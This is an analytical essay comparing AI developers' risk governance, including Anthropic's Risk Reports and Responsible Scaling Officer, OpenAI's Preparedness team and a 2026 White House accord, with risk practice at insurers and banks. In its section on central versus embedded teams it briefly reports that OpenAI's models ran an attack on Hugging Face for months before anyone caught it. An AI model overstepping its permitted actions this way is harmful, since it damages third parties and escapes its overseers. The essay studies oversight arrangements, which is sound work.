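Anthropic issues its Risk Reports every three to six months, more often than insurers usually complete an ORSA. Each report covers the models in use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August covered the period to 15 July. The reports cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports, including any model that does large-scale research autonomously.

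The policy also requires an unscheduled analysis if Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In the second case, the company has 30 days to publish its analysis.

These triggers depend on new models, so they don't cover a serious failure of safeguards on an old one. An insurer, by contrast, must reassess its risks after any significant change. An AI developer's version of the ORSA should probably have triggers for failures like the one on the contractor platforms, model theft, and new ways of bypassing safeguards.

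| | Insurer's ORSA | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company and its business plan | Public models and the riskier internal ones |
| Regular timing | Usually once a year | Every three to six months |
| Unscheduled assessment | After any significant change in risk | After certain new models |
| Internal challenge | Board challenges the results | Staff give written feedback |
| Outside reader | Supervisor | Public, with redactions; sometimes external reviewers |

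### Internal critique

The experts who draft a Risk Report ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The colleagues' comments go first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who usually approve the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the full version and can see whether the public version leaves out anything important. An insurer's board has a more active role because it is supposed to shape the assessment before approving it.

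In August, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The 24-minute review found the section on misalignment largely faithful to the record, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an informative incident. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over the risk rating. Anthropic considered the criticisms fair and published them, but did not address them in more detail before publication.

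A model reviewing an assessment of models like itself is not independent, as the review acknowledged, but the model's access to internal records gave readers details they would otherwise have lacked. An insurer's internal audit team has similar access without the same conflict of interest.

### External review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redacts information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, and the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least request one next time.

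When the policy requires a review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information.

METR has reviewed parts of the reports without waiting for a compulsory review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The criticism therefore seems to have had some effect, although Anthropic could have ignored it.

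The terms for the August report varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or prevented its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors speed up their research. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders had to take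 much of the reasoning on trust.

### Units, buffers and supervisors

Like a bank, an insurer can measure different risks in money and add them up. Anthropic supports its risk ratings with terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". These judgements can be useful, but they cannot be added up, and a reader cannot tell how much worse "low" is than "very low". When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" in August, it said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. An insurer that became less certain about its losses could add a specific amount to its estimate.

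AI developers also lack an equivalent of the capital buffer. An insurer can use its own funds to pay for losses after they happen, but money cannot reverse a harm such as a pandemic. The nearest equivalent would be a safety margin. Under its original policy, Anthropic aimed to leave a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and a capability threshold. In 2024, Anthropic found that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and dropped the specific figure.

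An insurer also faces consequences when it falls short of a capital requirement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a comparable rule in Anthropic's early policy, under which the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current policy commits Anthropic to delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors, although the company may still pause at other times.

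An insurance supervisor can raise a company's capital requirement if it finds that the company's risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions or that its governance is seriously deficient. The ORSA does not change the requirement automatically, but it gives the supervisor evidence for raising it. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures to reduce serious risks from general-purpose models and to restrict the models themselves, but AI developers have no equivalent capital requirement that the Commission could raise.

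METR has no such powers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but it could not require Anthropic to strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model.

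## Named risk officers at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is one of the two people who usually approve a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. METR, which is outside the company, can criticise Anthropic's decisions but has no part in making them. Anthropic has published the most detailed description of such a post among the major AI developers. A few others give a senior person a similar title or some of the same duties, but most have not publicly made any one person responsible for severe risks.

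### The post and its holders

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and repeated the promise in later versions, according to GovAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post for the first year. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over with the October 2024 version, according to the website AI Productivity. The July 2026 policy does not name the RSO, so it does not show whether Kaplan still has the job. Both men combined the post with a senior technical role, which the Basel Committee's rule against dual hatting would discourage at a bank.

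When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found mostly procedural problems. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with tests it considered better, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months because rushed tests were less reliable. A policy's owner typically has to notice such lapses, decide how much they matter and perhaps propose a better rule.

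### Duties under the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as the member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO's duties include proposing changes to the policy, approving decisions about developing and deploying models, reviewing major contracts, overseeing the policy's implementation, handling reports of possible breaches, and deciding how to interpret the policy's wording.

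Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) reviews contracts because a business deal can weaken a safeguard. If a partner wanted to offer Anthropic's models without the usual filters against biological weapons, for example, the RSO would have to consider whether the Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it.

Overseeing implementation includes ensuring that the work has enough resources. Anthropic has to produce regular Risk Reports, maintain a public roadmap of safety goals, brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The policy does not define "sufficient resources". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimated that its stronger security standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of employees, but the July 2026 version has no such figure.

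Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on how the threshold is interpreted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold for automated research at a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic meant the rate at which AI improves, but changed the wording in April because readers had noticed that it could also refer to the productivity of researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily make twice as much progress, since they may still have to wait for computing power. A model could therefore double their productivity well before it reached the threshold.

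The RSO also has one power that does not depend on the chief executive's agreement. An external review is compulsory if Anthropic has concluded that a model is past the automated research threshold and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the report does so. Once Anthropic has reached that conclusion about a model, the RSO can therefore trigger a review that the chief executive considers unnecessary.

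### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The table compares the RSO's role in the last version before the 2026 rewrite with the role in the July 2026 version.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall responsibility | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Carry out the policy |
| Approval | Training and deployment decisions | Development and deployment decisions |
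| Contracts | Deployment partnerships | Major contracts, including deployment partnerships |
| Serious breaches | RSO promptly notifies the board | Company promptly notifies the board |
| Extra testing | RSO can order a full assessment | No specific power |
| Further training | RSO can set a lower limit for a model just below a threshold | No specific power |

The RSO's overall responsibility is now narrower. In 2025, an RSO who thought the policy had missed a danger could point out that the job was to reduce catastrophic risk. Today an RSO could propose an amendment, but the job description offers less support for doing anything else.

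The RSO has also lost the two powers over testing and training. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to assess a model fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in how to get the most out of a model. The RSO could order a full assessment even if a model met neither condition.

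If a model was just below a threshold, the RSO could also restrict further training until stronger safeguards were ready. For example, if the model's effective compute was 100 units, training could normally continue to 400 units before the next full assessment, but the RSO could stop it at 150. Of the RSO's powers, this was the closest to a bank CRO's power to set limits.

Anthropic may not have intended to weaken the RSO's role. The old powers belonged to a system of tests and triggers that the company largely replaced with regular Risk Reports, and in February it described its new governance commitments as similar to the previous ones. The change log lists no change to the RSO's duties in the four updates since, so the new wording probably dates from the February rewrite. The RSO still has to approve relevant development decisions, which could serve the same purpose as a training limit,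 but the policy no longer describes a situation in which the RSO alone can restrict training.

### Reports of possible breaches

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a possible breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They have at least two people to report to, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and an executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed breach, document its findings and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

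Suppose an engineer finds that a filter described in the latest Risk Report has been off for a week on one product and nobody has recorded the change. The RSO oversees the policy's implementation, so the engineer's report is partly a criticism of the RSO's work, even if the RSO knew nothing about the filter. The engineer may therefore prefer to tell the other executive. If the company dismisses the engineer's report, the directors should still learn of it in the next quarterly update, possibly three months late and in a short summary.

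If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, so the RSO cannot be the only person who sees it. But the policy does not specify who investigates the report or require the RSO to stay out of the investigation.

The 2025 process depended more on the RSO. Staff could notify the RSO anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the RSO to the board. The RSO also updated the board on substantial cases and overall trends, so the board might never have heard about a report that the RSO considered unfounded. The current process seems better on this point because the board gets information about every report, although the RSO no longer has a personal duty to alert it to serious breaches.

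Anthropic also updated its separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which it released to staff in February 2026 and published in March. Employees can now ask informally about a possible violation, which should help because much of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires judgement. An engineer may not know whether a missing filter is a breach or a permitted change that Anthropic will disclose in its next Risk Report.

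Anthropic's annual outside review provides a further check, but only on the main procedures. A reviewer could find that the company had failed to give the board its quarterly update. The review does not cover whether the RSO was right to approve a particular model.

### Similar posts at other developers

Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, delegates responsibility to its chief scientist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies these two companies and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, as the only ones besides Anthropic whose safety frameworks mention anything close to an executive risk officer. None of the three describes the role in detail, so outsiders cannot learn much from the frameworks about what these people must do when a test result is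 bad.

"Responsible AI" usually includes fairness, privacy and reliability, so Microsoft's responsible AI officer may well cover more kinds of harm than Anthropic's RSO. At Cohere, as at Anthropic under Kaplan, a senior scientist is also responsible for risk.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have appointed a chief risk officer in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI had a head of safety, but in July 2026 *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both the research and safety teams would take over the role. One person would then be answerable for safety while also running the research that creates much of the risk. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI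 says the team remains.

Some developers have not published a framework in which such a post could appear. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, the French developer Mistral AI was one of six companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but had not produced one. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

A voluntary agreement with the White House may lead to more internal oversight in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covered a December 2026 meeting between the government's AI task force and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company must have an external auditor and an internal team that monitors the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is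 no penalty for missing the date. A company could set up the team without making any one person answerable for its work.

### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises the people responsible. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the overall score.

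A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 75% if it covers the practice in substantial detail with minor gaps. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25%. More broadly, the frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

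Companies that mention a risk officer do not always describe the rest of their governance well. Cohere was one of the four companies with credit for a risk officer, but its score for governance as a whole was 7%, the lowest of the 12. OpenAI, which was not one of the four, scored 35%, behind only Anthropic and G42.

The study also suggests that developers could improve their governance fairly easily. A company that adopted the best published practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the largest gap in the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that other industries offer precedents for governance, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still developing. A company can appoint a risk officer and publish a job description without waiting for those methods to mature.

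But the scores measure what companies have written down. A developer may have a capable risk officer but not mention them in its framework. It may also have a legal reason to promise little, since California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Other companies fail to do what they promise. According to the study, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

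Two of the scores need extra caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Anthropic's 75% is for the 2025 version of its policy. The current version keeps the post but defines it more narrowly and omits some of its powers, so the same researchers might score it lower.

### The RSO compared with a bank's chief risk officer

The RSO is closer to the owner of one important policy than to a bank's CRO, mainly because the job covers fewer risks. A bank's CRO oversees risks from unpaid loans to failed computer systems. The RSO's policy covers catastrophic risk, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in sensitive settings, and one concerns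 automated research. None specifically covers cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to pause work on Astra. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no cyber threshold either, but it listed cyber operations as a capability needing continued assessment.

Both officers help to set limits. A CRO turns the board's risk appetite into limits for each business, while the RSO and the chief executive propose thresholds for Anthropic's board to approve. They differ in how they establish that someone has crossed a limit. In the earlier bond desk example, the risk manager could check the $6 million loss against outside prices. The RSO has to judge whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert, and colleagues may reasonably disagree. The RSO therefore has more discretion than a CRO, but objections are harder to prove.

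The RSO's approval is part of the decision to develop or deploy a model, whereas bank rules mainly require a CRO to monitor, challenge and report. The RSO has the stronger formal role in this respect. However, an RSO may find it harder to criticise a model after approving it, just as a CRO who approves loans finds it harder to criticise them.

A CRO has a clearer duty than the RSO to look for new dangers and report them. The RSO oversees the safeguards that Anthropic has promised and shares the Risk Reports with the board, but the RSO's six duties do not explicitly include searching for risks the policy has missed. This gap is common among AI developers. No company in the SaferAI study scored more than 10% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

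Anthropic's policy also lacks the pay and dismissal protections that most of the bank rules give a CRO, and it does not specify who appoints the RSO.

Anthropic handles its other risks through a Usage Policy for customers, a research programme on AI's effects on society, and separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024, it also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. A bank-style CRO would be responsible for a leak of customers' conversations, or for a model that gave poor medical advice to millions of people. Neither would normally fall within the listed duties of Anthropic's RSO, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not make any other officer responsible for them.

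## Central risk teams at AI developers

A chief risk officer can oversee a whole bank only because a central risk function collects figures from every part of it. This single team sees all the company's severe risks, judges them by common standards, and reports the overall picture to management and the board. EU law gives an insurer's risk staff much the same task. AI developers employ many people who work on safety, but few developers have published anything to suggest that one team combines all their results. OpenAI's Preparedness team probably came closest, but in August 2026 the company and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team still existed.

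### What a central team does

Several other teams at an AI developer deal with safety, and it is easy to mistake one of them for a central risk function.

| Team | Main question | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | How can we make models safer? | Training methods, monitoring techniques, papers |
| Trust and safety | Who is misusing our products? | Usage rules, closed accounts, reports to the police |
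| Evaluation | What can this model do? | Test results, usually for one model or one danger |
| Central risk function | How much severe risk is the company taking overall, and is that within its limits? | Common standards, a combined report for management and the board |

Suppose a customer asks a model how to make a virus more contagious. Safety researchers have developed ways to train the model to refuse, evaluators have measured how much it could help if it complied, and trust and safety staff may close the customer's account. The central risk team has to judge how much risk remains after these measures, and whether the company is as strict about biology as it is about hacking.

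Comparing safeguards across risk areas is difficult without common standards. The biology lead might accept a safeguard after expert attackers have failed to break it in 200 hours, while the cyber lead might accept one after 20. The difference may be justified, but someone has to notice it and check whether it is.

Separate reports can also hide a shared weakness. Suppose the leads for biology, cyber and automated research each estimate a 1% chance that their safeguards will fail badly in the coming year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. But if all three leads rely on the same monitoring system, and a fault in that system is the main way their safeguards could fail, the chance is close to 1%, about 10,000 times higher. Each lead's estimate would be correct, but none of the reports would reveal the shared weakness. The insurer that held bonds from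 the towns it insured against floods had the same problem.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published that December, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks require very different expertise, so putting them under one team and one set of rules was a step towards a central risk function.

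The team's job was also broader than that of a bank's risk department. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the team both assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Designing safeguards is first-line work, while assessing whether they are good enough is second-line work.

The team changed heads often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes the first two changes, neither of which OpenAI announced publicly. In July 2024, the company moved Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, from the team to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and described his new role as "intern" on a team that applied AI to healthcare.

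An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those responsible for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The company had moved governance of this work to its Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness, a role he held for about five months.

### The 2026 reorganisation

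In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

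The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web, summarising the report, added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself. The company described the change as "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

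OpenAI disputes this account. On 18 August a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain as head of safety. OpenAI tracks these three areas most closely under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, so by its account each area still had a leader, and one executive could compare findings across them. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

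The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether senior people in several teams who report to the same boss still count as a Preparedness team. OpenAI had described a similar division of work in 2025, so the change in July may have been smaller than the word "disbanded" implies. But Scandinaro's old job covered catastrophic risks as a whole, and Jain's job covers many other things as well. Under Heidecke, the head of safety systems was also responsible for aligning models and for some of the reward systems used to train them.

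For a central risk function, reporting lines matter less than whether someone compares the leads' standards and writes a combined report. Jain or her staff may do this, but OpenAI's statement to The Next Web described only the reporting line.

In September, OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. The rating is good evidence that the company still applied its framework after the reorganisation, but weaker evidence of a central risk function, because a cyber lead could have made the assessment without knowing much about the company's other risks.

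### Central or embedded

Companies that split up a central team often embed its specialists in the teams that build the product, where they learn about problems earlier. A biologist working with the training team may hear that a new dataset contains laboratory protocols and ask to have them removed before training starts. A separate department might discover the effect months later, when the finished model does unusually well on a biology test.

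A central team can also become isolated. The Next Web says warnings may go there "to be filed rather than acted on", because the people who write the assessments don't work closest to the models. It notes that many security organisations have moved their analysts into engineering teams for this reason. The argument is stronger for AI than for banking because new models arrive every few months and a specialist's knowledge quickly goes out of date.

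A risk specialist embedded in another team usually sees one danger or one product, and shares the deadlines of the colleagues whose work they assess. Someone who tested the biology filters on Anthropic's main product would not have noticed that the filters were off on its contractor platforms. A central team can find shared weaknesses that are hard to see in separate reports. It can also keep track of what the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it.

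A named team is also easier to hold accountable. When OpenAI had one, regulators, reporters and its own staff knew whom to ask about a decision on catastrophic risk. If several senior people share the work and the company does not publish their names, outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to disclose.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 does not clearly favour either side. Its models' attack on Hugging Face ran for months before anyone caught it, according to The Next Web, even though the central Preparedness team still existed. The company then slowed work on Astra in August, after the team's reported end, so it could still act cautiously without a central team, if the Financial Times is right.

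Banks combine the two approaches. In the earlier bond desk example, the risk manager covered a single desk and knew its positions, but worked for the CRO, who saw the losses on every desk. An AI developer could similarly place biologists and security specialists alongside its engineers, and have a small central team set their standards, review their work and combine their results. This seems better than choosing one approach, although the specialists would have to satisfy both the engineers they sit with and the central team. OpenAI's current arrangement could work this way if Jain's staff do the central team's work.

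### Other developers

The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 mostly describe committees, executives or individual risk owners. Companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council would review the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. Such a council can compare several models and dangers, but it depends on other people's reports and has less time for each risk than a full-time team.

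At Meta, the research and product teams reviewed a model's residual risk, with help from reviewers in several disciplines where needed, and a leadership team considered the result. Each model gets a broad review, but this process does not by itself make anyone responsible for adding up the risks across models.

Under Microsoft's framework, test results and a recommendation went to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. That programme covers the whole company, so it may be the closest of the four to a central risk function, although it also deals with much less severe harms.

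xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk. This resembles OpenAI's division by subject. An owner for each risk helps to prevent neglect, but somebody still has to compare the owners' judgements.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 frameworks and found that none described an established central risk function, although OpenAI had created its Preparedness team in 2023. This matters because a company that has not publicly committed to a central team can break it up without changing its framework.

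### The White House Accord

An agreement with the US government may soon give several developers a central risk team. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

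The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it has four layers of controls and audits. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on several deadlines with the government's AI task force at a meeting on 3 December. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took part. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the December deadlines, and the table combines them with the September commitments.

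| Layer | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; prevent models from hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
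| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and the auditors; ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these voluntary measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

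The internal team's value will depend on how each company interprets its role. In September, the job was to check the controls. Such a team might check whether the biology filters were on in every product, and whether the monitoring system raised an alarm when someone switched them off. In December, the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post described a team "to monitor model safety". That could mean testing the models themselves, which most large developers already do, so a company that followed only the December wording could rename its evaluation team and change little else.

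The deadlines make this more likely. The companies had only four weeks from the December meeting to form their teams, too little time for most to recruit experienced people from outside, so they will probably have to start with existing staff. But the teams form a month before the minimum standards are set, so their members have a chance to influence the standards they will later use.

### Whether the internal team would be a second line

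Both risk staff and internal auditors check controls, so the task alone does not settle which line the team would belong to.

The reports of the accord describe the internal team slightly differently. In Mascellino's account, the board committee hears from the teams that run the controls and from "the internal and external auditors". This wording suggests that the internal team is internal audit, since it is the only group of internal checkers in the four layers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* instead refers to internal and external reviewers, and calls for an "empowered" internal team. Neither account specifies what powers the team should have.

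If the team is internal audit, it should not write the standards that it later checks. The accord would then provide for a first line, a third line, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no second line. Auditors could tell the board after a launch that a filter had failed, but nobody would be specifically responsible under the accord for advising the engineers beforehand or arguing that the standard for the filter was too low.

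A second-line team could do both, and the external auditor could check its work. This reading seems better for developers without a central risk function. The controls cover cyber, biological, chemical and alignment risks, so a team that checked them all would see most of the severe risks that developers' frameworks address.

Even so, the team would need to go beyond the accord by looking for dangers that no existing control addresses and combining its findings into an overall judgement of the company's risk. Otherwise it could accurately report that every filter was working while the company released a model with a dangerous ability that no filter was designed to catch.

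In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI presented the programme as part of fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered this plausible but argued that the programme fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

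OpenAI must form a separate internal team by 31 December, because these assessors do not count as one. The risk leads who report to Jain already have the expertise and cover the main dangers. But if they or their colleagues also build the safeguards, they would be checking their own work, and OpenAI would need other people to check at least the safeguards.

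## Independence and reporting lines

AI developers have promised the White House that they will have internal oversight teams, but these teams will be of little use if the people they check can cut their budget or choose what they see. A risk officer is independent if they can reach and report an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. A director or an outside reviewer can't observe this independence directly, but they can check the arrangements that make it more or less likely.

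### Six things to check

| Part | What to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who receives the officer's reports, and who can edit them first | The head of research softens a warning before the board reads it |
| Pay | Who sets the officer's pay, and what it depends on | A bonus depends on launching a model by June |
| Dismissal | Who can fire the officer or move them to another job | The chief executive reassigns an officer who has objected twice |
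| Budget and staff | Who decides how many people and how much computing power the team gets | The team may repeat any test but has no computing power to do so |
| Information | Which models, logs and messages the officer can see without asking permission | The officer gets a summary that leaves out the failed tests |
| Goals | Whether the officer is also responsible for research or products | The officer has to approve a model whose training they led |

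A chief risk officer can be independent in some respects and not in others. The reporting line is the easiest to see because it appears on the organisation chart, but an officer who reports to the board still depends on the chief executive if the chief executive sets their bonus.

If the board must approve the dismissal of a head of risk, it should also have to approve a transfer. In 2024, OpenAI moved the first head of its Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning. The move may have had nothing to do with his views on risk, but a rule that covered only dismissals would not have applied to it.

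The bank rules cover most of the six parts, whereas Anthropic's policy leaves out the RSO's pay and dismissal.

### Expertise and seniority

Independence is easy to confuse with expertise, which is the ability to judge the evidence, and with seniority, which affects how much attention an objection gets. A young biologist on an evaluation team may understand a virus test better than anyone else in the company but have no way to reach the directors. A retired bank supervisor on the board has seniority and independence but may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. A chief scientist has expertise and seniority but is not independent, because they are also responsible for the research.

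Schuett lists a lack of independence and a lack of skill as separate weaknesses of the second line. Even highly skilled risk staff may gradually adopt the risk attitudes of the people pursuing profits if they work too closely with them.

Hiring or training can fill a gap in expertise, and promotion can help an officer whom nobody listens to, but neither helps an officer whose bonus depends on launches. Promotion may make this problem worse, because senior executives tend to own more shares and have more of their reputation tied to the company's plans.

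### How shared mistakes weaken a second review

A second review is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose the research team and the risk team each review a model, and each has a 10% chance of missing a given problem. If their mistakes are statistically independent, both miss it 1% of the time. But two teams that use the same tests, make the same assumptions and work to the same deadline tend to miss the same problems.

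Let p₁ and p₂ be the two teams' chances of missing the problem, and r the correlation between their misses. The chance P that both miss it is:

P = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the chance that both would miss the problem if their mistakes were unrelated. The second adds the effect of shared mistakes. It comes from the definition of correlation, which is the excess, P − p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two misses' standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

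If the research team and the risk team each have a 0.1 chance of missing a problem, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the chance P that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 problems, both teams would miss 55, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The risk team misses 10% of all problems but 55% of those the research team has missed.

The table shows some other cases. The research team misses 10% of problems in all of them.

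| Risk team's own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0 | 8% |

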